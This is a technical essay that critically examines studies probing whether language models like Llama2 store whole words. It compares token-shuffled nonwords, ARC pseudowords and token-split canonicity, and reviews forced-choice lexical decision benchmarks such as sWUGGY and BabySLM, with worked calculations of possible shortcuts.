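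Nonwords make up half of the set, so if 5% of them were really words, a perfect probe would score 97.5%. Accidental words at that rate could explain only a modest part of the gap between 89% and 100%. They would also make errors harder to interpret, because some apparent false alarms would be correct answers.

The paper describes no step for removing such strings, but anyone who reuses the set can check the code Kaplan and colleagues released for a filter. Comparing the finished list with a large dictionary is a more direct check and would catch every real word except those too new or too rare for the dictionary.

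The tokenizer may not split a shuffled string back into the tokens it was built from. For example, joining "un" to "it" gives "unit", which a tokenizer would normally keep as one token. If a researcher gives the model the two tokens separately, the model receives a sequence that would almost never have appeared in its training data, and the probe might detect that oddity. Joining the pieces and running the tokenizer again avoids this, but the string no longer ends in the token "it", which upsets the balance of last tokens. The string may also have a different number of tokens from the one intended. Kaplan and colleagues write that they tokenized both groups with the Llama2 tokenizer, which suggests that they ran it on the joined strings. Discarding every nonword that the tokenizer doesn't split into the intended tokens would solve the problem, but it would remove some items and require a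 final recount.

The same difficulty affects the other three models. Llama3, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times the size of Llama2's, and splits many strings differently. If the researchers gave all four models the same strings, the balance they built for Llama2 would hold only approximately for the others. The similar curves are still useful evidence that the result isn't peculiar to one model, but they are weaker evidence that the probe ignores individual tokens in each model.

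### The penultimate-token control

Kaplan and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the model might be recognizing common token sequences instead of whole words. For words with at least three tokens, they gave the probe the hidden state of the second-to-last token, such as "h" in "unhappiness", which is split into "un", "h" and "appiness". They reasoned that a word's inner tokens occur with its opening tokens just as often as its final token does. If co-occurrence explained the high accuracy, the probe should do about as well on "h" as on "appiness".

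It reached only 61%. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the high accuracy on last tokens depends on the presence of a whole word, not on co-occurrence.

That conclusion is too strong, because the hidden state for "h" has less co-occurrence information. At "h", the only pair available to the model is "un + h". At "appiness", the model can also use "h + appiness" and the non-adjacent pair "un + appiness". The last token would therefore be more informative even if the model only tracked familiar pairs. The same would be true if it had a real lexicon, since "unh" could still become "unhappy" or nonsense. Both explanations predict a drop, so the control can't distinguish between them as intended.

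How large a drop should co-occurrence produce? Imagine a classifier that rejects a string as soon as it meets a pair of neighboring tokens that never occurs in real words. Let q be the probability that a pair in a shuffled nonword happens to be one that does occur. The classifier accepts every real word, and after two tokens it has caught a share 1 − q of the nonwords, so its accuracy is

(1 + 1 − q) / 2 = 1 − q/2

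An accuracy of 61% implies that q is 0.78. If the next pair has the same chance of being familiar, the classifier's accuracy after three tokens is 1 − q²/2, or about 70%. This is well below 89%, so the control counts against the simplest version of the co-occurrence explanation. But the two pairs may not be equally informative. Short opening tokens like "un" and "h" can combine with many others, while "appiness" can follow very few. If only 28% of the second pairs were familiar, the accuracy after three tokens would be 89%.

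The calculation is crude, and it clearly errs in assuming a classifier that never rejects a real word, since the researchers report that the probe recognized only 43% of real words from their second-to-last tokens. The 89% also covers the whole set, including the 53% of words that have only two tokens. The control can't be run on those words because their second-to-last token is their first, so its hidden state can't reflect any earlier part of the word. A fairer comparison would use last-token accuracy for only the words with three or more tokens.

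The 61% result is too far above 50% to be an accident, though Kaplan and colleagues call it "nearly at chance level" on their project page. About 4,700 of the words have at least three tokens, so a test set with a fifth of them has about 940 words. With as many nonwords, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, which puts 61% roughly ten standard errors above 50%. The chance level would be higher than 50% if the shuffling produced unequal numbers of long words and long nonwords, and the paper doesn't report those numbers. If the numbers were equal, the hidden states contain some information about whether a string is a word before the model has processed all of it. That information could come from familiar token pairs or from beginnings that no English word has.

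Pair frequencies could also plausibly reach the hidden state through the first attention layer. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined this layer in GPT-2. The layer has twelve attention heads, and each separately determines how much to draw from each earlier token. Using only the model's weights, the paper calculated how strongly each head links one token to another. When the current token is "iens", the earlier token with the strongest link in two of the heads is "sap", which makes "sapiens". For "tarian", it is "Liber".

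In the best head, the strength of the link distinguished pairs that form two-token sequences from other pairs with an average AUROC of 0.88. The same head also links "Jackson" strongly to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it seems to connect tokens that belong together, whether they form a word or a name. If Llama2 has similar heads, its last-token state would receive more from the preceding token in "directing" than in "gling", and a probe might detect the difference. Kamoda and colleagues didn't test Llama2 or train a probe on nonwords, so their findings are only a reason to take the co-occurrence explanation seriously.

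### Separating familiar pairs from known words

For two-token words, it is hard even in principle to tell whether a model has a lexicon or only tracks token pairs, because a list of the pairs that make up these words is already a list of words. The two explanations differ only for pairs that occur inside longer words. For example, "un + h" is a familiar pair because of "unhappiness", but "unh" isn't a word. A model that tracked only pairs would accept it, while a model with a lexicon should reject it.

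Longer strings allow a better test. Suppose the tokenizer cuts "adhesion" into "ad", "h" and "esion", and "unhappiness" starts with the tokens "un" and "h". A researcher could then build the nonword "unhesion", in which both neighboring pairs, "un + h" and "h + esion", occur in real words. If a probe could still separate such nonwords from real words, the familiarity of neighboring pairs would no longer explain its success. Random shuffling will rarely produce these strings, so the researcher would have to search for them. The researcher would also need to match the frequency of the pairs in nonwords and real words, because a pair can occur in a real word and still be rare.

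Other experiments by Kaplan and colleagues provide better evidence for a lexicon than the control does. In one, they took the last-token hidden state of a multi-token word and inserted it in place of the word in a new prompt to repeat the word twice. Using states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B reproduced the original word in 64% of cases. It reproduced 77.4% of the words from at least one layer.

A familiarity signal wouldn't let the model repeat a word from a single vector, because the model has to recover which word it was. But a state that retained "un", "h" and "appiness" side by side might be enough. The researchers report results for real words only. If the model could repeat "quickeum" equally well, the experiment would be weak evidence for a lexicon, and if it couldn't, the evidence would be much stronger. It would also help to know whether the probe rejects the same words that the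 model never repeats.

Another experiment, which avoids part of this problem, took words that have their own token, such as "eating", and split them into a stem and a suffix. For 85% of the words, the hidden state for the suffix came to resemble the full word's stored vector more than any other vector on the tokenizer's list. That share fell to 18% when the researchers cancelled the feedforward updates that pointed toward the full word, in about 5% of layers. Cancelling the same number of random updates had little or no effect. There is no obvious reason for a state that kept "eat" and "ing" as separate pieces to resemble the vector for "eating", so the model must be doing more than detecting that the pieces go together. However, these are common words, while the nonword experiment used only words without a token of their own.

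### Good and bad splits of real words

Busigin and Pinter's probe uses only real words, comparing token splits that work with splits that don't. Llama2-7B handles "gender" well when it is split into "g" and "ender", but badly when it is split into "ge" and "nder". Using only real words means that nobody has to decide whether a string is a word, and no real word can be mislabeled as a nonword.

The label comes from the model's own treatment of the unsplit word. Let u be the hidden state at the last token of the split version and v the state for the single token, both taken at layer 30 of Llama2-7B. The researchers define canonicity as the cosine similarity between them:

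canonicity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. "G + ender" scores 0.98 and "ge + nder" scores 0.36. The measure also predicts whether the model's most likely next token is the same as for the unsplit word. It was the same 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth. After "advance + d", the likely continuations included "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet".

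The probe had to separate the highest fifth from the lowest, using the hidden state at an early layer. The researchers discarded the middle three fifths, which made the task easier than judging an arbitrary split. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all the splits of a given word in the same fold, so that the probe couldn't learn something about the word "gender" from one split and use it on another.

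Their scores of 0.94 and 0.97 are for Llama2-7B. Across the twelve models they tested, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. They also trained a probe on isolated words in Llama2-7B and tested it on other words in sentences, where it scored 0.91. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the particular words or on whether they appear alone.

A classifier could still rely on the last token. In the examples that Busigin and Pinter print, the bad splits include "advance + d", "show + n", "media + n" and "corpo + r", where the last token is a single letter. The good splits of the same words are "ad + vanced", "sh + own", "med + ian" and "cor + por". If this pattern is typical, a classifier could get many of the labels right from the length of the last token. Keeping the splits of each word together doesn't prevent this, because "advance + d" can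 be in the training data while another word ending in a separate "d" is in the test data. The shuffled-label check can't detect it either. Kaplan and colleagues balanced their last tokens to remove this kind of cue.

Busigin and Pinter did control for the last token in their experiments on copying internal states between runs. They built 6,409 pairs of splits that share a last token, such as "po + or", which works, and "err + or", which doesn't. Another 6,254 pairs share a first token, such as "fo + lder" and "fo + od". When both splits have the same last token, that token can't explain why one succeeds and the other fails. A probe trained and tested on the pairs that share a last token would therefore give a cleaner measurement than the published one.

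The copying experiments also provide evidence about co-occurrence. Attention passes information between neighboring tokens in all text, so its effect might not be specific to split words. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure with ordinary two-word sequences, for example by copying an attention output from "the cat" into "a cat". This closed 6.2% of the gap between the two runs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Attention in this layer evidently matters much more when the tokens form one word. Fixed phrases such as "Michael Jackson", whose parts also belong together, would be a more demanding comparison.

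The two groups disagree about what the model does with the combined information. Kaplan and colleagues think that the feedforward networks retrieve the word from memory. Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of one early feedforward network from zero to four times its normal strength. Average canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the output approached its normal strength, then declined. They found no point where the word suddenly appeared, and argue that this rules out the model looking up a discrete entry. Kaplan and colleagues had described their lexicon as "soft", with several vectors contributing to each word, so the two groups may disagree less than it seems. If the model does build words gradually, it may have no sharp boundary between rare words and plausible nonwords, which would explain some of the probe's errors.

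Busigin and Pinter's method compares a split word with its unsplit version, so it requires words that the tokenizer can represent as a single token. No word in the set by Kaplan and colleagues meets this condition. For words like "unhappiness", which a model always receives in pieces, researchers need another standard of success or a set of nonwords.

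## Why ARC nonwords were easier to separate

Kaplan and colleagues describe the ARC comparison in an appendix to the March 2025 version of their paper, as a check on the token-shuffled set. The first version, from October 2024, doesn't include it. They ran the probe on the last token of ARC nonwords at each layer and plotted the accuracy beside the curve for their own set, which is lower.

The appendix shows the ARC result as a graph and describes accuracy on the shuffled set as "slightly lower". Accuracy on the shuffled set peaked at 89%, so "slightly" could describe quite different results. An ARC peak of 91% would mean about a fifth fewer errors, while a peak of 95% would mean fewer than half as many. With 4,000 test items in each set, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.4 percentage points. Higher ARC accuracy at many layers is only a little more convincing than at one,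 because every layer processes the same strings.

### The case for less bias

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that their procedure "effectively mitigates potential biases". The argument is strongest if both tests used the same real words, because the nonwords must then explain the gap. Psychologists designed ARC items to look like words, so they should be hard to tell from real ones. If they are easier for a probe to separate from real words than shuffled tokens are, they probably contain cues that shuffling removes. Accuracy on the shuffled set is only slightly lower, so most of what the probe detects doesn't seem to depend on those cues. After repeating the shuffled test on three other models, the researchers describe the models' ability as "unaffected by co-occurrence biases or morphological artifacts".

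Part of this is right. Shuffling balances the last tokens of words and nonwords, and nothing in ARC's design does that. But a lower score is not in itself evidence of less bias. Suppose a probe scored 94% on the ARC set, and someone then reversed the labels of a random 5% of the test items. The score would fall to

0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 6% = 89.6%

Every shortcut would remain. A score can also fall because the nonwords are more like real words, which makes a test harder but not necessarily fairer.

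The comparison also can't detect a cue that both sets share. Adjacent tokens in real words probably occur together more often in training text than those in either kind of nonword, so a probe could use this cue on both sets. Repeating the test on other models wouldn't rule this out, because they could all have learned which tokens tend to occur together.

### Short nonwords and long words

Kaplan and colleagues don't say which real words they paired with the ARC items, how many items they used, or how they chose them from the database. The number matters because unequal numbers of words and nonwords would raise the chance level. The simplest assumption is that they reused their 10,000 Gutenberg words and drew an equal number of ARC items.

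In that case, the words and nonwords would differ greatly in length. All ARC items have one syllable, while "unhappiness" has four and "Unitarianism" has seven. The Gutenberg sample also leaves out most common one-syllable words, which are single tokens. Short strings would therefore probably be nonwords, and long ones almost certainly words. The shuffled nonwords, by contrast, have about the same average length as the words.

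How much could length contribute? Suppose it settles 60% of the items, because those strings are either longer than any nonword or shorter than any word. A probe with no knowledge of words could guess the rest and get half of them right:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80

ARC items have a maximum length, so a one-sided length difference may be more realistic. If 60% of the words are longer than every ARC item, a probe can label those strings as words and everything else as nonwords. It then classifies 60% of the words and all of the nonwords correctly, which again gives 80% accuracy on a balanced set.

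A length cue adds much less to a probe that already performs well. Let s be the share of items that length settles and a the probe's accuracy on the rest. The total is then

accuracy = s + (1 − s) × a

If length settles 60% of the items (s = 0.60) and the probe is 89% accurate on the rest (a = 0.89), overall accuracy is 95.6%. Length raises this probe's accuracy by less than 7 points, compared with 30 points for a probe that would otherwise guess. If length settled only a fifth of the items, accuracy would be 91.2%. A small gap between ARC and the shuffled set is therefore compatible with a strong shortcut in the ARC set.

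These figures assume that the probe makes full use of length, which a nearest-neighbor probe may not do. Its distance measure weights all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state equally, so the probe can't learn to focus on the ones that reflect length. Length helps only if it moves the hidden states far enough to change which stored items are closest.

### Different tokens

Choosing short words would remove the length cue, but words and nonwords could still differ in their tokens. The table compares a real word, two nonwords of the kind ARC contains, and two shuffled nonwords that the probe mistook for words. The split of "unhappiness" comes from an example by Kaplan and colleagues. The other splits are plausible illustrations, and a particular tokenizer may split the strings differently.

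| String | Source | Illustrative split | Tokens | Letters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unhappiness | Real word | un + h + appiness | 3 | 3.7 |
| splink | Sound and spelling rules | spl + ink | 2 | 3.0 |
| phrouth | Sound and spelling rules | ph + r + outh | 3 | 2.3 |
| nonwith | Shuffled tokens | non + with | 2 | 3.5 |
| quadruropic | Shuffled tokens | quad + ru + ropic | 3 | 3.7 |

"Phrouth" and "quadruropic" both have three tokens here, but the tokens of "phrouth" are much shorter, so matching the number of tokens would still leave a difference in token length. Short tokens also tend to have different frequencies from long ones, since a single letter such as "r" can be a token in almost any unfamiliar string.

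The last token matters most, because the probe reads its hidden state. Many of the Gutenberg words probably end in tokens such as "ing" or "ness", which one-syllable nonwords can hardly ever have. Let p_word(b) be the share of words that end in token b, and p_ARC(b) the share of ARC items that do. On a balanced set, the best possible accuracy for a classifier that sees only the last token is

½ × Σ_b max(p_word(b), p_ARC(b))

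For example, the last tokens might fall into three groups, each treated as a single token. Suffixes such as "ing" end 50% of the words and 5% of the ARC items. Fragments such as "outh" end 10% of the words and 60% of the ARC items. All other tokens end 40% of the words and 35% of the ARC items. The best accuracy is half the sum of the larger share from each group, (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.40) / 2, or 75%. In a perfectly shuffled set, the two shares are equal for every token, so the best accuracy is 50%.

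Any accuracy above chance before the first layer must come from the choice of last tokens. The shuffled set starts near chance. Kaplan and colleagues write that ARC has the highest accuracy "across layers". If that includes the starting point, and the ARC set is balanced, last tokens explain at least some of the gap between the two sets at that point. They could also explain some of the gap in later layers, because the model carries information about the last token forward. If the two accuracy curves instead started together and separated only after a few layers, the ARC nonwords would become easier to separate only once the model had combined their tokens.

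### Plausible in sound, not in morphology

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be higher on the ARC items because they are "morphologically plausible". This is puzzling, because nonwords with a plausible structure should be harder to tell from real words.

The description also doesn't fit how the ARC database was made. Rastle and colleagues built its one-syllable items from constraints on sound and spelling, which leaves little room for morphology, so "phonotactically plausible" would be more accurate. Shuffled nonwords such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic" have more morphological structure.

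A better explanation may be that ARC items lack morphemes that the real words have. *Phonotactic and Morphological Effects in the Acceptability of Pseudowords* observes that long English words tend to break down at least partly into morphemes, rather than being a random sample of acceptable sound sequences. If the Gutenberg words follow this pattern, a probe could treat familiar morphemes as a sign of a real word. That would work well on the ARC set but less well on shuffled nonwords, which often contain the same morphemes. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the probe accepted some shuffled nonwords because they shared sub-word structures with real words.

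ARC items resemble English words to a reader, who can pronounce "phrouth" and notice that it rhymes with "mouth". But *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* argues that tokenization restricts what models know about pronunciation, and Chen and colleagues found that models respond only weakly to the patterns within pseudowords that guide people's judgments. Much of the care that went into designing ARC may therefore make little difference to a model, and its pseudohomophones, about one in seven items, may be no harder to separate from real words than the rest.

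This makes the original result less surprising. ARC nonwords are hard to tell from real words for someone who reads by sound and spelling, but they may be easy for a model that has learned which tokens make up long words.

### Many versions of the same nonword

The size of the ARC database could also help a nearest-neighbor probe. Its 358,534 items cover a limited range of syllables, often with several spellings of the same sounds. "Phrouth" and "frouth", for example, would be pronounced identically. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe may classify the test item correctly just because it resembles a stored nonword.

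A random selection of 10,000 items would include about one in 36 of those in the database. A nonword with 100 close relatives in the database would have about 2.8 of them in the selection and, after the researchers set aside a fifth for testing, about 2.2 in the training set. The probe takes a vote among only four neighbors, so two close relatives could supply half of the votes. This requires the relatives to have similar hidden states, which they may not, because a tokenizer may split "phrouth" and "frouth" quite differently.

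Shuffled nonwords also resemble other items, but a string ending in "ing" resembles both words and nonwords, so similar items are less likely to indicate the right answer. To check whether this similarity matters, a researcher could put each group of items that share a pronunciation, or a vowel and ending, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. If the ARC score fell, the original score depended partly on similar nonwords stored from the training set.

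### Wrong labels in the shuffled set

The cues discussed so far may raise the ARC score, but accidental words such as "directly" may also lower the shuffled score. If they make up 5% of the nonwords, a perfect probe would score 2.5 points lower.

The actual probe is far from perfect, so the effect on its score is different. It accepted 84% of the real words and an estimated 6% of the nonwords. If 5% of the nonwords are really words, as before, and the probe accepts 84% of these too, they would account for 4.2 of the 6 percentage points (0.84 × 5%). The remaining 1.8 points would be true nonwords that it wrongly accepted. Removing the accidental words would raise accuracy on nonwords from 94% to about 98%, and overall accuracy from 89% to 91%.

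In the extreme case, every nonword that the probe accepted as a word would be a real word formed by accident. About 7% of the nonwords would then be real words, and removing them would raise overall accuracy to 92%. Wrong labels in the test set could therefore explain a gap of two or three points between ARC and the shuffled set, even if ARC contains no shortcut, but they couldn't easily explain a much larger gap. This limit is approximate because wrong labels in the training set would also make the probe less accurate on nearby real words, so removing those labeling errors might raise accuracy further.

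Some nonword labels are debatable. Shuffling could produce "museumless", which few dictionaries list but most readers would understand. A model that treats it as a word is arguably not mistaken, and a dictionary check wouldn't catch the problem. ARC's one-syllable items are seldom ambiguous in this way.

### How to separate the explanations

A fair comparison would use the same real words with both kinds of nonword, so that the choice of words couldn't explain the gap in separability. New and colleagues did this when they compared nonword generators in French.

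For ARC, the researcher would start with one-syllable words that the tokenizer splits into at least two tokens. They would pair each word with two nonwords, one from ARC and one made by shuffling tokens. All three strings should have the same number of letters and tokens, and ideally the same last token. If the last tokens can't match, they should be similar in length and in how often they occur in text. A dictionary check would remove any real words from both nonword sets.

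These conditions would leave far fewer than 10,000 words, because most short words that appear often in books have their own token. Shuffling a short word is also more likely to produce a real word, so the dictionary check would remove more strings. And a result for rare one-syllable words might not apply to words like "unhappiness". But even a few hundred well-matched triplets could show whether a large gap remains. With 500 test words and 500 nonwords of each kind, each score would have a margin of error of about two percentage points at 89% accuracy.

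The researcher would then train one probe on the words and ARC nonwords and another on the words and shuffled nonwords, and test each probe on both sets. Training words should not appear in either test. If both probes do about equally well on both sets, they have probably learned something that doesn't depend on how the nonwords were made. That could be knowledge of words, but it could also be the familiarity of token pairs.

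Suppose instead that the probe trained on ARC scores 93% on new ARC items but 65% on shuffled nonwords, while the probe trained on shuffled nonwords scores about 90% on both sets. The ARC probe would have relied on something specific to ARC, and the high ARC score in the original comparison would look inflated. If both probes did badly on the other set, each set would seem to have its own cue, which would weaken the claim that shuffling removes bias.

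Other results would point to particular explanations for the gap:

| Possible cause of the gap | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Word length or number of tokens | The gap shrinks when both sets match the words on these properties |
| Different last tokens | The probe separates ARC items from words before the first layer |
| Similar nonwords in training and test sets | The ARC score falls when each family of similar items stays in one set |
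| Real words among the shuffled nonwords | The shuffled score rises after a dictionary check |
| More familiar morphemes in the shuffled nonwords | The probe trained on ARC accepts many shuffled nonwords that contain prefixes or suffixes |

A nearest-neighbor probe can fail on unfamiliar nonwords even without a shortcut, so a drop between sets doesn't prove there was one. If ARC items and shuffled nonwords occupy different regions of the model's internal space, a shuffled nonword may be closer to some stored words than to any stored ARC item. Repeating the test with a probe that looks for a single direction, like the one Busigin and Pinter used, would help check this. If a direction learned from ARC also separated shuffled nonwords from words, the nearest-neighbor probe's failure would be due more to the probe than to the model.

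## Sound and letter sequences as a shortcut

Words and nonwords that match in length and tokens can still differ in how typical their letter or sound sequences are. The nonword "misk" contains only sequences that are common in English, but "flirp" ends in one that hardly any English word contains. If the nonwords in a set have less typical sequences than the words, a model that has learned which sequences are common can favor the words without having stored any of them.

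The best evidence about this cue comes from tests in which researchers give a model a word and a nonword and check which string it assigns the higher probability, without using a probe.

### Choosing the more probable string

Language models learn to predict text, so they assign a probability to any string. For a model that reads one letter at a time, the probability of "milk" is a product:

P(milk) = P(m) × P(i | m) × P(l | mi) × P(k | mil) × P(space | milk)

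*Comparing Character-level Neural Language Models Using a Lexical Decision Task* (Le Godais, Linzen and Dupoux, 2017) used such probabilities to test small networks. The researchers first looked for a cutoff probability that would divide words from nonwords, but couldn't find a good one. Every extra letter multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a long word can easily score lower than a short nonword. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

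They therefore switched to a forced choice, a format psychologists had used for a vocabulary test in 1993. Each word is paired with one nonword of similar length and spelling, and the model is correct if it gives the word a higher probability, so chance accuracy is 50%. The researchers put a space on both sides of each string, because without a closing space the probability of "cat" would include "category" and every other string that starts with "cat".

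The researchers also checked whether the nonwords were hard enough to tell from real words. A program using only single-letter frequencies chose the word in 49.6% of word-nonword pairs, and one using only letter-pair frequencies chose it in 52.1%. The best networks chose it in about 95%, so they had clearly learned more than letter-pair frequencies. The researchers didn't run the same check with three-letter sequences.

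A forced choice is less open to shortcuts than a probe in one respect. A probe learns from labels, so it can treat typical spelling as a sign of either a word or a nonword. A forced choice always counts the more probable string as the model's answer, without fitting anything to the test set. Typical spelling generally makes a string more probable, so it raises the score when the words are spelled more typically than the nonwords, and lowers it when the reverse is true.

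But a forced choice can also miss knowledge that a probe would find, because a word's probability depends on how common it is as well as on whether the model has learned it. The hidden states might clearly mark a rare word as a word even though the model assigns it a very low probability.

### Spoken and child-directed tests

Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, adapted the forced choice for models that learn from audio recordings without any text. Their sWUGGY task has 20,000 test pairs, such as "brick" and "blick", read aloud by four synthetic voices. Wuggy supplied several candidate nonwords for each word, and a sampling program chose among them. Let a₁ be the share of pairs in which the word has the more common individual sounds, and a₂ the share in which it has the more common pairs of sounds. The program tried to minimize

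|a₁ − 0.5| + |a₂ − 0.5|

so that neither measure would favor the words overall. The first version balanced the full list but still gave an advantage to short words and common words. The researchers then balanced the pairs separately within bands of word length and frequency.

Nguyen and colleagues' best speech model chose the word over the nonword in 75.5% of pairs, and a model trained on phonetic transcriptions did so in 97.7%. Accuracy was higher for longer words. The researchers suggest this is because a short nonword like "tup" could still be the start of "tuple" or "tupperware", while "rhanoceros" stops matching any real word early on.

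A related experiment shows that a network can score well without having memorized the words. In *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the text of audiobooks and gave them a written version of the task. Accuracy was above 90% overall and around 80% for words that never appeared in the training text, which the networks couldn't have memorized. The researchers suggest that the networks recognized familiar morphemes, though typical letter sequences longer than two letters could also have helped.

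The test with unseen words is therefore a useful comparison for the main score, and researchers still use both. *GSLM2*, a November 2026 study of speech models, describes sWUGGY as having one subset of words that occur in a standard training corpus and another of words that don't.

Audiobook vocabulary is a poor match for models meant to resemble young children. Lavechin, Sy and colleagues (2023), in *BabySLM*, point to words like "rhapsodize" and "tercentenary" in the earlier benchmark. They instead took words from transcripts of conversations with children and made several nonwords for each. "Hello", for example, is paired with "lello", "pello", "sero", "dello" and "sello". Each word's score is averaged over all its nonwords, so one unusually easy nonword has less influence.

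The finished test has more than 90,000 pairs for about 18,000 words. Lavechin and colleagues balanced it on single sounds and pairs of sounds, and discarded any word whose nonword candidates all scored higher than the word or all scored lower. A network trained on phonetic transcriptions of 128 hours of family conversation was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a speech model trained on the same recordings.

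### Subword and character models

Most language models process tokens rather than single letters or sounds, and this seems to make a large difference. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) trained small models on the same 10 million words of text. Some models processed single characters, and others processed subword tokens from a vocabulary of about 8,000. The test paired 1,000 common words (more than 7 occurrences per million) and 1,000 rare ones (fewer than 0.7 per million) each with a Wuggy nonword, such as "monding" for "sending".

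The researchers presented the strings both alone and in sentences that originally contained the real word. The table includes one larger model, Pythia, which other researchers trained on 825 gigabytes of text.

| Model | Parameters | Common words, alone | Rare words, alone | Common words, in sentence | Rare words, in sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest character model | 0.5 million | 97.6% | 83.0% | 98.2% | 84.3% |
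| Largest character model | 22 million | 99.0% | 93.3% | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Smallest subword model | 2.5 million | 70.9% | 58.4% | 86.7% | 70.9% |
| Largest subword model | 30 million | 83.6% | 68.6% | 92.7% | 81.1% |
| Pythia (subword) | 1 billion | 87.5% | 83.2% | 97.7% | 97.9% |

On isolated common words, a character model with half a million parameters did better than a subword model 2,000 times its size. The gap shrank or disappeared when the words appeared in sentences. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that subword models can't reliably recognize words without context.

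The scoring method may explain part of this. It averages the log probability of a string over its tokens, and nonwords tend to have more tokens than words. Suppose "sending" is a single token with a log probability of −9, while "monding" has two tokens with −11 and −3. "Sending" has the higher total (−9 versus −14), but "monding" has the higher average (−7 versus −9). An easily predicted ending like "ing" raises the nonword's average, while the real word has no separate ending token to raise its own.

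This would explain why a subword version of GPT-2 in the same experiment chose the word over the nonword in only 35.6% of pairs with a common word, well below chance, but in 79.1% of pairs with a rare word. Common words are more likely to be single tokens, so averaging would hurt them most. Averaging wouldn't affect the character models, because Wuggy gives the nonword as many letters as the word. Putting "sending" in a sentence would help by making its one token easier to predict.

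Using totals would create the opposite bias, since every additional token lowers the total. A fairer comparison would include only word-nonword pairs with equal numbers of tokens. Without this control, the results show that the models performed differently on this test, but they are weak evidence that subword models know fewer words.

### The cue in three-sound sequences

Balancing pairs of sounds doesn't balance longer sequences. In *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling*, Ku and Pierrehumbert scored all 17,706 word-nonword pairs in BabySLM's development set, the portion set aside for tuning models. The real word scored better on two-sound sequences in 58.1% of pairs and on three-sound sequences in 70.3%. A model with no stored words could therefore get about 70% right by preferring typical three-sound sequences.

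The two-sound result is also above 50%, although Lavechin and colleagues balanced their pairs on this property. The two groups estimated their scores from different word lists, so a set balanced using counts from one list may not be balanced using counts from the other.

Ku and Pierrehumbert attribute the advantage of real words to language change. Words with typical sounds are easier to remember and pronounce, and speakers gradually alter words that contain unusual sequences. Their counting method may also contribute. They estimated how typical each sequence is from a dictionary of the training text, and they don't describe leaving a word out of the counts when scoring it. Each sequence in a real word from that dictionary has a count of at least one because the word itself is counted, while a nonword can contain sequences with a count of zero. Longer sequences are rarer, so this should raise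 the three-sound figure more than the two-sound one.

In *From Babble to Words*, Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models on 100 million words converted to phonemes. On BabySLM, the models given multi-phoneme tokens scored 67.3% and 71.2%, about what the three-sound strategy would achieve. Models given one phoneme at a time scored well above that level, at 87.8% and 89.6%.

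The higher scores can't come from three-sound sequences alone. Suppose the 89.6% model got every pair right in which those sequences favored the real word. If these were again 70.3% of pairs, the remaining 19.3 points must have come from the 29.7% in which the sequences favored the nonword:

(89.6 − 70.3) / 29.7 = 0.65

The model must have chosen the real word in at least 65% of the pairs where the three-sound cue favored the nonword. This bound is approximate, because Goriely and colleagues may not have scored exactly the same pairs. For Lavechin and colleagues' network, which scored 75.4%, the same calculation gives a lower bound of only 17%, so the cue could explain most of that network's correct choices.

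### Scoring a string

*Phonotactic and Morphological Effects in the Acceptability of Pseudowords*, an earlier study by Needle, Pierrehumbert and Hay, explains that pairs of sounds capture the tendency of consonants and vowels to alternate but miss much of English syllable structure, including patterns that span a syllable boundary. In that study, people rated invented words as more word-like when their sound sequences were more probable.

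Ku and Pierrehumbert use the same kind of three-sound score. They add two start symbols and an end symbol to the string, find the probability of each sound given the two symbols before it, and sum the logarithms:

S(w) = Σ log P(sound | two preceding symbols)

The probabilities come from a dictionary in which every word counts once, however often it occurs in text. Let c(h, x) be the number of times the sound x follows the two-symbol context h, c(h) the number of times any sound follows h, and t(h) the number of different sounds that do. If x has followed h at least once, then

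P(x | h) = c(h, x) / (c(h) + t(h))

For example, suppose the sounds "m" and "i" occur together 100 times in the dictionary, with 20 different continuations, and "s" follows them 24 times. The probability of "s" is 24 / (100 + 20), or 0.20. With invented values for the other steps, "misk" would score as follows:

| Step | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| "m" at the start | 0.05 | −3.0 |
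| "i" after start and "m" | 0.15 | −1.9 |
| "s" after "m" and "i" | 0.20 | −1.6 |
| "k" after "i" and "s" | 0.10 | −2.3 |
| end after "s" and "k" | 0.30 | −1.2 |
| Total | 0.000045 | −10.0 |

A sequence that never occurs in the dictionary still gets a nonzero probability. The formula reserves a share t(h) / (c(h) + t(h)) for unseen continuations, here 20/120, and multiplies it by the probability of the sound given only the one before it. If "b" never followed "m" and "i" but had a probability of 0.03 after "i" alone, it would get 0.005.

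Longer strings have more steps and so lower scores. Scores are therefore only comparable between strings with the same number of sounds.

### Building matched and inverted pairs

Ku and Pierrehumbert used this score to build a new test of 4,129 pairs. A program proposed nonwords of four to seven letters, choosing each letter based on the two before it. They lowered its temperature setting to 0.3, which made common choices much more likely. If "a" follows a pair of letters twice as often as "o" does, the program picks "a" about ten times as often (2^(1/0.3)). This produced many nonwords with very typical spelling.

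The selection stage used sounds instead of letters. For the matched pairs, this stage was the matching procedure described earlier, which allows the two scores in a pair to differ by at most 2.0. If the scores are natural logarithms, one sequence can be up to 7.4 times as probable as the other. That limit is loose, but most pairs were far closer, and the average difference was below 0.2, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.2.

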